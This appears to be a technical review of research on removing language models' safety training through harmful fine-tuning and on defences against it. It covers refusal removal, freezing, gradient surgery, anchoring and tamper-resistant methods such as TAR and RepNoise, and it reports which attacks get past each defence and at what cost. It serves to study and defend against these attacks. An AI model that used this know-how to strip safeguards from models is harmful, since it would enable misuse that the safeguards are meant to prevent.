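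An attacker might want more than the model already offers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested what an attacker with a large budget could achieve. OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, good data, OpenAI's own RL methods and perhaps a million dollars or more for computing. At $3 per accelerator-hour, a million dollars buys about 330,000 hours, which is about 20 million times the one minute that is more than enough for the small run above.

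They first removed the refusals with an extra stage of RL that rewarded compliance. This brought the refusal rate close to zero with only light tuning of the settings, and the model's score on a hard science test stayed about the same. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

In biology, training raised many of the scores substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though it was trained on data made for that purpose. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one test and lower on all the others. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its "High" risk level. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio,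 the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool. So a cheap attack can achieve part of what the expensive training did.

The hacking results help to separate the two, because gpt-oss never refused those tests, and a large budget achieved very little when there were no refusals to remove. The training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. It solved none of the simulated-network exercises without hints, before or after training. Supervised fine-tuning and several ways of making repeated attempts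 added at most four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

This fits the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that new abilities are out of an attacker's reach. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL, so it had probably already made the easy gains. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was small and patchy, that better tools might have helped, and that they didn't try further pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Such pre-training seems unlikely to bring quick gains, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as the closed model o4-mini, which had seen twice as much biology-related text. The study also didn't vary the size of the update, so it can't show whether a dangerous ability needs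 a large one.

OpenAI was testing its own model before deciding whether to release it. It compared that model with other open-weight models that had not been given harmful fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues point out that this underestimates what the other models could do, which would make the extra risk from gpt-oss smaller still. But extra risk is measured against what is already available, and they warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level. They expect that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continues. An attacker would then only need to remove the refusals, not spend a million dollars adding the ability.

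## Can limits on the update keep a hosted model safe?

A provider of hosted fine-tuning runs the training, so it can limit the update by capping its rank or norm, freezing some weights, or removing certain directions from it. In published tests, such limits often help when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but they mostly fail against an attacker who chooses the data. Methods that preserve the model's answers to risky requests, instead of restricting changes to its weights, have done much better, but their published tests didn't include attacks designed to get around them.

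### Limits on rank and distance

A rank cap is the easiest limit to impose, because the provider sets the rank of the adapter. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tried a limit even stricter than a rank-1 adapter. They wrote the update to each matrix as

ΔW = ba

where b is a column and a is a row, fixed a at random, and trained only b. They did this with eight different random rows. Each time, Llama 3.1 8B ended up with an attack success rate above 65%, by a safety classifier's count.

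Any two of the eight updates were almost at right angles, and Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space. The right angles are expected because the rows were chosen at random, and random directions in such a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The evidence for the conclusion is that all eight attacks succeeded. But each attack trained one column for every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, about 1.4 million numbers in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred would be enough.

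To limit the norm, a provider can add a penalty on the distance from the original weights θ₀ to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A larger λ keeps the weights closer. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method for stopping networks from forgetting, multiplies each squared change by Fᵢ, an estimate of how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight:

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

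Lisa, a 2024 defence, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, with a penalty that keeps the weights from the two phases close together.

Lu and colleagues tested the plain distance penalty by training Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 8% after 60 steps to 73% after 600, although the distance from the original weights barely changed (0.90 and then 0.88). The weights had kept changing without moving farther away, until they reached a harmful setting. Training on a harmless task without a penalty moved them farther, by more than 2.

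A tighter penalty might have prevented the harm, and the model might also have learned the harmless task with a shorter move under a penalty. The test therefore shows that distance doesn't separate harmful updates from useful ones, but it doesn't show how short a harmful update can be. It is also weak evidence about elastic weight consolidation. If the Fᵢ measure sensitivity on harmful requests, that penalty roughly approximates the KL divergence from the original model's answers, so it is closer to a limit on behaviour than on distance.

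Lisa reduced harm only modestly in the same paper. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples in the data. Compared with no defence, Lisa lowered the average attack success rate from 70.7% to 52.5% and the average task score from 78.1 to 73.5. Lisa can also hurt task performance when the data is harmless. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 2 7B on school maths. Lisa cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 10.0%, but the maths score was only 14.4%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary full fine-tuning.

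### Freezing layers

To freeze weights, the provider multiplies the gradient G by a mask M before each step:

W ← W − ηM ⊙ G

Here η is the learning rate, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of M by the matching entry of G. The entries of M are 0 for frozen weights and 1 for the rest. Wei and colleagues had already found that freezing individual weights gave little protection, but a provider could instead freeze whole layers that seem important for refusals.

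Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They removed each model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. To find where the damage was, they copied the original model's activations at one layer into the damaged model. The damaged model still complied when the layer was shallow, but refused again when the layer was at or beyond a certain depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, that depth was about halfway through the 32 layers.

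Lee and colleagues then froze the first 18 layers of Llama, which cover that depth, and repeated the attack. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 92–96% to at most 1%, as it had without the freeze. The other five models, with layers frozen up to their own measured depths, refused at most 4%. When they copied activations into the newly damaged Llama, refusals returned at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15, because the attack had used the layers that were still free.

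Freezing did reduce the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged as harmful in all six models. In OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Across all six, 30% of answers were neither refusals nor harmful with freezing, compared with 7% without it. Many of these answers restated the request and then warned that it was illegal or unethical. Counting only standard refusal phrases therefore understates the benefit, though most of the frozen models' answers were still harmful.

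The benefit is much larger when the data contains only a few harmful examples. This table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests after training on 100 examples. In the first three rows, most of the examples were ordinary instructions.

| Harmful share of the data | Refusals, no layers frozen | Refusals, first 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
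| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0–1% |

Freezing layers makes fine-tuning only slightly less effective for the customer. With 5% harmful data, the loss on unseen examples of the task fell from 1.94 to about 1.54 with frozen layers, and to about 1.49 without. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data is accidentally a few per cent harmful, but does not protect a model from an attacker who can choose the percentage.

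A provider could freeze more layers. When Lee and colleagues left only the last layer trainable, four of the six models still lost nearly all their refusals, although the classifier flagged far fewer of their answers. OLMo-2-13B kept refusing at least 90% of harmful requests, and the classifier flagged none of its answers. So freezing all but the last layer can work on some models. Freezing the middle of the network isn't enough, because training only the first four layers made all six models harmful.

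### Projecting the finished update

Instead of restricting training, the provider can let it finish and then remove part of the update. Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, keeps the part that lies in a subspace associated with earlier alignment. It starts from the difference between the aligned model and its pre-trained version, V = W_aligned − W_base, and uses it to build a matrix that filters the update. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the filter is

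C = VVᵀ / σ₁²

ΔW' = CΔW

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of V. The filter keeps the parts of ΔW that point along the strongest output directions of V and shrinks the rest. A threshold decides which matrices to filter, and the strictest setting filters all of them.

At that setting, the filter restored Llama 3.1 8B's refusals to 88–96% after one ordinary attack and 80–94% after another. But it left only 8–17% of the update's norm, so Lee and colleagues also tried shrinking each update to the same norm without changing its direction. Shrinking alone restored refusals to 48–78% after the first attack and 28–70% after the second. Much of the filter's benefit therefore came from undoing most of the fine-tuning, which would presumably also undo most of what a customer wanted. Kim and colleagues found that Safe LoRA lowered maths accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points at a gentler setting.

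Removing the strongest singular directions of the update is a more selective repair. Lee and colleagues removed the top two from each matrix, which restored refusals to at least 76% in four models after short fine-tuning runs that changed only the attention modules. On Llama, the repair weakened when the attack trained longer or changed more types of matrix. It failed completely against an attack that spread its update evenly over the adapter's 16 directions, because removing two of them left most of the update in place.

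The even spread is easy to detect, since none of 75 harmless fine-tuning runs produced anything like it. But a detector for it caught only 3 of the 14 attacks that the repair failed to undo. Ten of the other 11 were ordinary fine-tuning runs whose updates had the same spread as harmless ones.

The repair also reduces task performance somewhat. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on mixed data and removed just enough directions to bring back refusals. On average, the repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in how well they predicted the correct answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely the answers they generated matched the correct ones.

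### Removing a direction from the gradient

Gradient surgery intervenes at every training step. In Yi, Li and colleagues' *SafeGrad* (2025), the provider keeps a small set of safety examples and calculates two gradients, g_user from the customer's data and g_safe from the safety examples. If their inner product is negative, a step that helps with the customer's data makes the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

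g' = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

The result is at right angles to g_safe, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss unchanged. The safety loss is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to harmful prompts. The method then adds a multiple of g_safe, which trains the model to stay safe.

Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to judge whether film reviews are positive, and mixed varying amounts of harmful data into the training data. Accuracy is averaged over all the mixtures.

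| Method | Attack success, 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeGrad was about as effective on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with average attack success rates of 2.9% and 5.8%. Fine-tuning with SafeGrad gave a higher score on school maths than fine-tuning without a defence (66.2% against 60.0%), but it used nearly four times as much memory-time (memory multiplied by hours).

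Yi and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which have millions of trainable numbers in models of this size. Surgery removes only one direction out of those millions at each step, so it would be surprising if that alone made such a difference. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data was harmful, so removing the conflicting part shortens the gradient by only about 0.1% and 1.3% respectively. These small corrections could add up if they always oppose the same drift, but the added safety gradient may well account for most of the difference.

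The choice of safety loss matters. With only 10 safety examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% when the model was trained to reproduce the refusals. Yi and colleagues don't report a run with the KL loss but without surgery, which would show how much the surgery contributes. Either way, the method works by preserving the model's answers to risky prompts, not by keeping the update small.

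### Changing the coordinates before freezing

Kim and colleagues argue that freezing works poorly because safety is spread over many weights, and that a change of coordinates can gather it into fewer. They collect the inputs to each matrix as the model reads harmful prompts with safe answers, and find the directions along which these inputs are strongest. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, they rewrite the weights as

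W̃ = WU

Since U only rotates the input, Wh = W̃(Uᵀh) for any input h, and the model computes exactly what it did before. They then freeze the 10% of entries in W̃ to which the loss on the safety examples is most sensitive, and train the rest. Each entry of W̃ is a weighted sum of a whole row of W, so when an entry is frozen, the individual weights in that row can still change as long as their changes cancel out in the sum.

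On Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on harmless school maths, this method (WSR-Tune) lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 6.9%, and maths accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. The attack success rate is an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Choosing weights to freeze the same way but without rotation lowered it to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Kim and colleagues also tested two variants that each added an arbitrary rotation of the matrix's output to their own rotation, and these gave 8.2% and 8.4%. Most of the protection came from freezing sensitive weights, and their rotation added one or two points.

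The comparison with LoRA is more awkward. This table shows the attack success rate and accuracy after Kim and colleagues trained two Llama models on harder, competition-style maths. WSR-LoRA is the adapter version of their method.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, attack success | Llama 3.2 3B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.7% | 21.5% | 9.3% | 12.1% |
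| WSR-Tune | 6.4% | 22.4% | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| LoRA, no defence | 8.2% | 24.8% | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| Lisa with LoRA | 6.8% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 6.3% | 23.0% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| WSR-LoRA | 6.8% | 25.7% | 4.2% | 24.0% |

On the 8B model, LoRA without any defence was about as safe as WSR-Tune and scored nearly twice as high in maths. WSR-Tune looks good there mainly because it is compared with a poor full fine-tuning run. The table also shows that Lisa's accuracy on the 8B model was less than a point below that of full fine-tuning but 14 points below that of LoRA, which is the fairer comparison because Lisa trains with LoRA.

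### Is low-rank training safer by itself?

The table is only weak evidence that a provider can protect a model by offering only LoRA. After harmless training, both Llama models had a lower attack success rate with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But the 8B model scored 12.1% in maths after full fine-tuning, against 25.3% with LoRA, which suggests that the settings for full fine-tuning were badly chosen. A run that damages a model's maths may damage its refusals too, whatever the rank of the update.

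The advantage disappears when the data is harmful. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, training on 100 harmful examples removed all refusals with either method, and the classifier flagged at least 94% of the answers. Hossain and colleagues also found almost no difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning under attack, and the older LLaVA models learned more from the harmful part of the data with LoRA. Low-rank training may reduce accidental damage, but these results give no evidence that it protects against poisoned data.

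### Why blocking directions leaves so much room

The dimension-counting argument from the image experiments helps explain why these limits fail. A provider who blocks k of a model's D directions leaves D − k open. In a model with eight billion weights, blocking a million directions leaves 7,999 million open, and the attacks with a fixed random row succeeded using about 1.4 million.

The provider could instead limit the number of directions in which the weights can move, but a limit low enough to stop an attack would probably stop many customers as well. Training 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large to meet the threshold for matching sentences, and training a few hundred gave Qwen models much of their gain in maths. Removing refusals probably needs no more than these tasks, because it also brings out something the model can already do.

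This argument assumes that the blocked directions have no special role. If every harmful update had to use a small, known set of directions, blocking that set would be enough. The tests on freezing layers are evidence against such a set, at least one made up of whole layers, because the attack shifted to the layers that were not frozen. Ponkshe and colleagues also found no separate safety subspace, which is further evidence against it.

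### Would a limit on length help as well?

The number of dimensions doesn't measure how far the weights have to move. The harmful weights in a small subspace may be far from the starting weights, and a cap on the norm of the update could then prevent fine-tuning from reaching them. The following estimate of how much further away they might be is a new, unpublished calculation.

Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss. For a short step of length ε, the loss falls by at most

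ε‖g‖

if the step can go in any direction. If the step has to stay within a subspace, only the part of g inside that subspace counts. A random subspace with d of the D dimensions contains on average a share d/D of the squared length of g, so the loss falls by about

ε‖g‖√(d/D)

A step within a d-dimensional subspace must be √(D/d) times as long as a step in the full D-dimensional space to reduce the loss by the same amount. With D = 355 million, as in RoBERTa-Large, and d = 200, the factor is about 1,300. A norm cap that doesn't hinder training in the full space could therefore be very restrictive in a small subspace.

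The estimate assumes that the loss falls in proportion to the length of the step, that the subspace is random with respect to the gradient, and that the gradient stays the same throughout. None of these assumptions holds over a whole training run, and the true factor over a full run is probably much smaller than the formula gives. If full fine-tuning moves RoBERTa-Large's weights by 1% of their norm, the formula implies that training 200 numbers would need an update 13 times the norm of the weights. An update that large would surely wreck the model, yet training 207 numbers worked.

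The formula also shows why blocking a few directions isn't enough. If k of the D directions are blocked, the step becomes √(D/(D − k)) times as long. Blocking one million of 355 million directions makes it 0.14% longer, and doubling its length would require blocking three-quarters of them.

More importantly, a random subspace lengthens a customer's steps by the same factor as an attacker's. A norm cap would separate the two only if the open directions held much more of the useful gradient than of the harmful one. Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how hard that is. They chose which directions to freeze to favour safety, and those directions held 53% of the energy in activations from safety examples and 36% in those from maths problems. If the gradients were split in the same way, a harmful step would have to be about 1.5 times as long as it would be with nothing frozen, and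 a useful one about 1.2 times.

Measured norms don't support the estimate either. Lee and colleagues froze 28 of Llama's 32 layers, which left one-eighth of the matrices of each type trainable. If the gradient were spread evenly, the formula would predict an update with √8, or 2.8, times the norm of the unrestricted attack's. The change to each trainable matrix was 1.57 times as large, but the whole update had only 0.55 times the norm, and it still removed nearly all refusals. The attack that spread its update evenly was just as harmful as an ordinary attack, with a norm of 0.23 per matrix against about 0.61. Ordinary attacks evidently move the weights much further than they need to.

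Training happened to produce updates with these norms, and an attacker facing a cap might find still smaller ones. Shrinking a finished attack did bring back many refusals, so a tight enough cap must work. But defending by shrinking an update after training is much easier than defending with a cap that the attacker can train against. An experiment would settle the matter if it combined a small random subspace with a norm cap and compared harmful with useful fine-tuning at each setting. The attacks with a fixed random row come close to this experiment, since the formula gives a factor of 64 for a matrix with 4,096 inputs, but Lu and colleagues didn't combine them with a cap.

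### Limiting the model's answers

Lu and colleagues conclude from their tests that a provider should leave the weights alone and fix the result of the computation. The last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers h, the final hidden state, and the score of each possible next token t is

score(t) = h · wₜ

where wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Whatever route the computation takes through the earlier layers, it has to pass through h to affect the answer. Before fine-tuning, the provider records h for a few harmful prompts, called anchors, at the point where the model is about to begin its answer. During fine-tuning, the provider adds a penalty for moving away from these records:

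L = L_task + λ × (average over anchors x of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²)

Here h₀ is the original model's hidden state. The weights can take any values as long as the model responds to the anchors as it did before.

With eight anchors and 10% harmful data, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.7% over four tasks, compared with 70.7% without the defence. The average task score was 78.2 with the defence and 78.1 without it. When 30% of the data was harmful, the attack success rate was 7.3%. Training took 7% longer with the defence. A much stronger penalty lowered accuracy on the film-review task by about 1.7 points. Results were similar on Qwen2.5 7B and slightly worse on Gemma 1.1 7B, where the attack success rate reached 10.3% with 30% harmful data.

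A single anchor worked nearly as well as eight. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that the final hidden states for different harmful prompts lie close together and far from those for film reviews, so holding one in place tends to hold its neighbours too. But film reviews are easy to distinguish from harmful prompts. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, may lie much closer to the anchors, and the reported task scores don't show how the model treats them. A defence tested only on harmful prompts can look perfect even if it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' attempts to restore refusals by changing activations, a Qwen model refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of plainly harmless ones.

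The last layer is different from the others. When Lu and colleagues applied the same penalty at other depths, the attack success rate was 76.8% at layer 2 and still 55.9% at layer 30. It fell to 5.8% only at layer 32, the last one. This fits Lee and colleagues' results from freezing layers. In both cases the attack could use any layers above the protected ones, and there are none above layer 32.

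But the penalty fixes only the state from which the model chooses the first token of its answer. Safety training is already concentrated in the first few tokens, and this defence protects mainly the first. It doesn't directly constrain later tokens, so an attacker who knew about it might target those. Lu and colleagues tested a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, and the defence lowered the attack's success rate from 65.7% to 4.7%. That attack is harder to notice, but it wasn't designed to get past the anchors. Removing the top two directions also looked reliable across four models until Lee and colleagues tried an attack designed to defeat it.

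## Can a model be released in a form that resists fine-tuning?

The developer of an open-weight model can't impose any of these limits, so all the protection has to be built into the weights before release. The attacker already has the defended model when choosing the data, the learning rate and the length of training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences that a developer could apply before release. In later tests, the best-known ones slowed an attack only by a small factor, unless the attacker kept to a very low learning rate.

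### What a defence has to achieve

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for such a defence: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability. It assumes an attacker who can pay for a limited amount of fine-tuning but couldn't train a language model from scratch.

Resistance can be strong or weak. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful fine-tuning, and φ the highest level the developer will accept. Strong resistance means

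f(t) ≤ φ for every t

so no amount of training makes the model harmful. Weak resistance only requires f(t) to stay below φ for more steps than the attacker can afford. That takes a very large number of steps. By the earlier estimate of about a cent for a short attack, a defence that multiplied the steps by 1,000 would raise the price only to about $10.

Stability means the defence doesn't make the released model worse at harmless tasks or easier to jailbreak. Generalisation means the defence also works against harmful data the developer didn't have, ideally including other kinds of harm. Trainability means people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about as many steps as they could without the defence. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But without trainability,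 people with no bad intentions would also want to undo the defence.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During the defence's own training, TAR repeatedly simulates several steps of a harmful fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form as

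L = L_align(θ) + λR(θ')

where θ' stands for the weights after the simulated attack. L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to see after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tried TAR on two goals, restricting knowledge about weapons and preserving refusals, and called it the first method to withstand the attacks in their tests. It does poorly on stability, since Hossain and colleagues found that the TAR version of Llama 3 8B had lost much of its general ability before anyone attacked it.

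Booster, a method from 2025, rehearses only one step. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, describe how it works. If g_h is the gradient of the loss L_h on harmful examples, the simulated step has a fixed length ε:

θ' = θ − ε g_h / ‖g_h‖

Booster then penalises the progress that this step makes:

L = L_align(θ) + λ[L_h(θ) − L_h(θ')]

If the step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6λ. Training is meant to find weights where a step of the same length lowers the loss only to, say, 2.9. The penalty doesn't depend on the loss after a hundred steps, so a model can have a low penalty and still be easy to attack with a longer run.

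Two successors appeared in 2026. Antibody uses a related penalty and also trains the model to give a generic refusal after the simulated step. Its full version reweights the customer's examples during later fine-tuning, which only a hosted provider can do. Akram and colleagues combined Booster with an older method, Vaccine, which trains the model to stay safe when small disturbances push its activations in the worst direction. After an attack on Llama 2 7B, the combined method scored lowest for harmful content on OpenAI's moderation tool, while the model trained with Booster alone refused most often, at 50%. But they tested each method with one run on ten prompts, so 50% means five refusals, and the sample is too small to rank the methods.

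RepNoise, from 2024, changes the activations instead of simulating an attack. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful answers look like random noise, which should leave fine-tuning with less to build on. In Zloczower and colleagues' notation, the loss is

L = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ)

The second term makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, and R_purge measures how far the activations on those answers are from noise. If the information were really gone, an attacker would have to teach it to the model again.

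### Making harmful training ruin the model

A developer could also let the attacker fine-tune the model, but try to make the result useless. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful loss and of the loss on harmless tasks point in opposite directions, so a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the other. This is the kind of gradient conflict that the hosted defence SafeGrad removes. SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises the harmful loss directly.

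Two related methods build the trap differently. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that unlearning this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

All these traps share a weakness because the developer sets them at the released weights. The attacker's training moves the weights, which changes the gradients, and nothing keeps the gradients opposed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested SEAM and TAR and found that simple attacks could break such defences.

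### Strengthening what safety training added

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, propose a defence that needs no further training. They start from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, ΔW_align, and find its k strongest output directions. Then they add that part of the difference a second time, multiplied by α:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αUₖUₖᵀΔW_align

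The columns of Uₖ are the k directions. Perin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B safety training with DPO and found that six directions per matrix were enough to reproduce its refusals. With α = 1.25, those six directions become 2.25 times as strong. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning on five data sets.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 11% | 0% |
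| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Examples that give the model an obedient persona | 84.3% | 42.3% |

With LoX, the model could still learn harmless tasks, and its maths accuracy after fine-tuning fell only from 37.1% to 36.5%. It is less clear how much resistance LoX provides, because the harmful set in the table had only about 100 examples and the persona set about 10.

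Perin and colleagues attribute the effect to LoX moving the model to a flatter region, where small changes to the weights affect safety less. A simpler explanation may be that an attack now has to cancel a change 2.25 times as large as before. Under either explanation, a longer attack should eventually succeed. The directions that LoX strengthens probably also serve purposes other than safety, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main alignment directions also helped with learning maths.

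### Leaving the knowledge out

The methods above all start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered that knowledge out of the pre-training text. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than elicit knowledge it already has.

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't help a model that already exists. It also suits only knowledge that a developer can recognise in the training text and that most users don't need. It can work for some parts of biology, but would probably do little against fraud or harassment, which draw on general knowledge about people.

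### What sets the number of steps

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance as a question of speed. They ask how many steps gradient descent needs to get from the released weights θ₀ to some harmful weights θ*. Standard theory gives an answer that depends on the distance between the two and on L, the greatest curvature of the loss. Curvature here means how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For ordinary gradient descent, the number of steps that guarantees a gradient of length at most ε is

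k = (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

Nesterov's accelerated method is the fastest possible in the worst case among methods that use only gradients. On a bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is

k = √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

Doubling the distance multiplies the number of steps by four in the first formula and by about two in the second. Making L 100 times as large multiplies the number of steps by 10,000 in the first formula and by about 10 in the second.

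Curvature slows training because it limits how large a step can safely be. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½(Lx² + y²). With learning rate η, each step multiplies x by (1 − ηL) and y by (1 − η). If η is larger than 2/L, x grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges. With L = 10,000 and η = 1/L, training is stable, but y shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. With L = 1 and η = 1, both weights reach zero, where the loss is lowest, in one step.

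These formulas give worst-case guarantees. A large L permits slow training but doesn't prove that any particular attack will be slow. Most people also use Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, but Rosati and colleagues argue that such methods still depend on L.

The theory suggests three changes a defender could make. One is to surround the model with bad minima, which are low points in the loss where training gets stuck before the model becomes harmful. Rosati and colleagues dismiss this option because these minima are rare in deep networks and extremely hard to find, and because noise in training can move the weights out of them.

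Another defence is to make the harmful weights further from the released weights. But the earlier measurements of Qwen3 after RL suggest that fine-tuning normally ends close to where it started. The dimension-counting argument may explain why the distance is hard to increase. If the weights that suit a task form an enormous set, moving away from some of them leaves others nearby. Rosati and colleagues note that methods designed to increase the distance have not worked.

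That leaves raising the curvature, which is how their own defence works.

### How quickly the defences give way

Researchers can easily overstate how long a defence lasts, as *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed for RepNoise and TAR. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes to the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data were enough to overturn the conclusions of the original tests. An attacker can make any of these changes without understanding the defence, for example by repeating a failed run with another seed.

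Rosati and colleagues ran a broader test on versions of Llama 3.1 8B (Llama 3 8B, according to their appendix) that other researchers had defended. They trained each version on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and tested it on 255 others. They counted the training steps, of six questions each, until the model scored over 60%, and stopped after 510 steps if it hadn't. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods, which try to make a model lose its knowledge of a subject.

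| Model | Score before training | Steps, lowest learning rate | Steps, learning rate 0.00001 | Steps, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8% | not reported | over 510 | 126 |

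How well TAR resisted fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, it seemed very hard to break, with a score of only 30.7% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, the score passed 60% after 66 steps, or about 400 questions. This was about three times as many steps as the undefended model needed, but by the cost estimates above, the extra steps would add almost nothing to the price of an attack.

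ELM's result suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The model's accuracy started below the 25% expected from guessing and passed 60% after training on about 140 questions. The correct answers to 140 four-choice questions contain at most 280 bits of information. The wording of the questions may have taught the model a little more, but most of the knowledge it needed must already have been in its weights.

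The defences did no better at preserving refusals. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the undefended model gave harmful answers to over 60% of test questions after 63 steps, compared with 76 steps for TAR and 130 for RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise kept harmful answers below 10% for nearly 2,600 steps. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain its poor result.

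Filtering the pre-training data resisted fine-tuning best, but the comparison is loose because the filtered model isn't a version of Llama. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but this is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because that is about the lowest rate at which even the unfiltered version learns effectively. At the highest rate, the filtered model passed 60% after 126 steps.

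It also passed 60% at the lower rate, in about 200 steps, when each step averaged over many more questions. Rosati and colleagues think filtering may make the harmful gradient noisy, so that averaging restores a usable signal. But that run also used about ten times as many questions in total as the one that failed, which may be enough to explain the result. Either way, an attacker who already has suitable training questions can get past this test fairly quickly. A multiple-choice score of 60% is still far from the practical knowledge someone would need to do harm, and the test doesn't measure how much training that would take.

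### Training for longer

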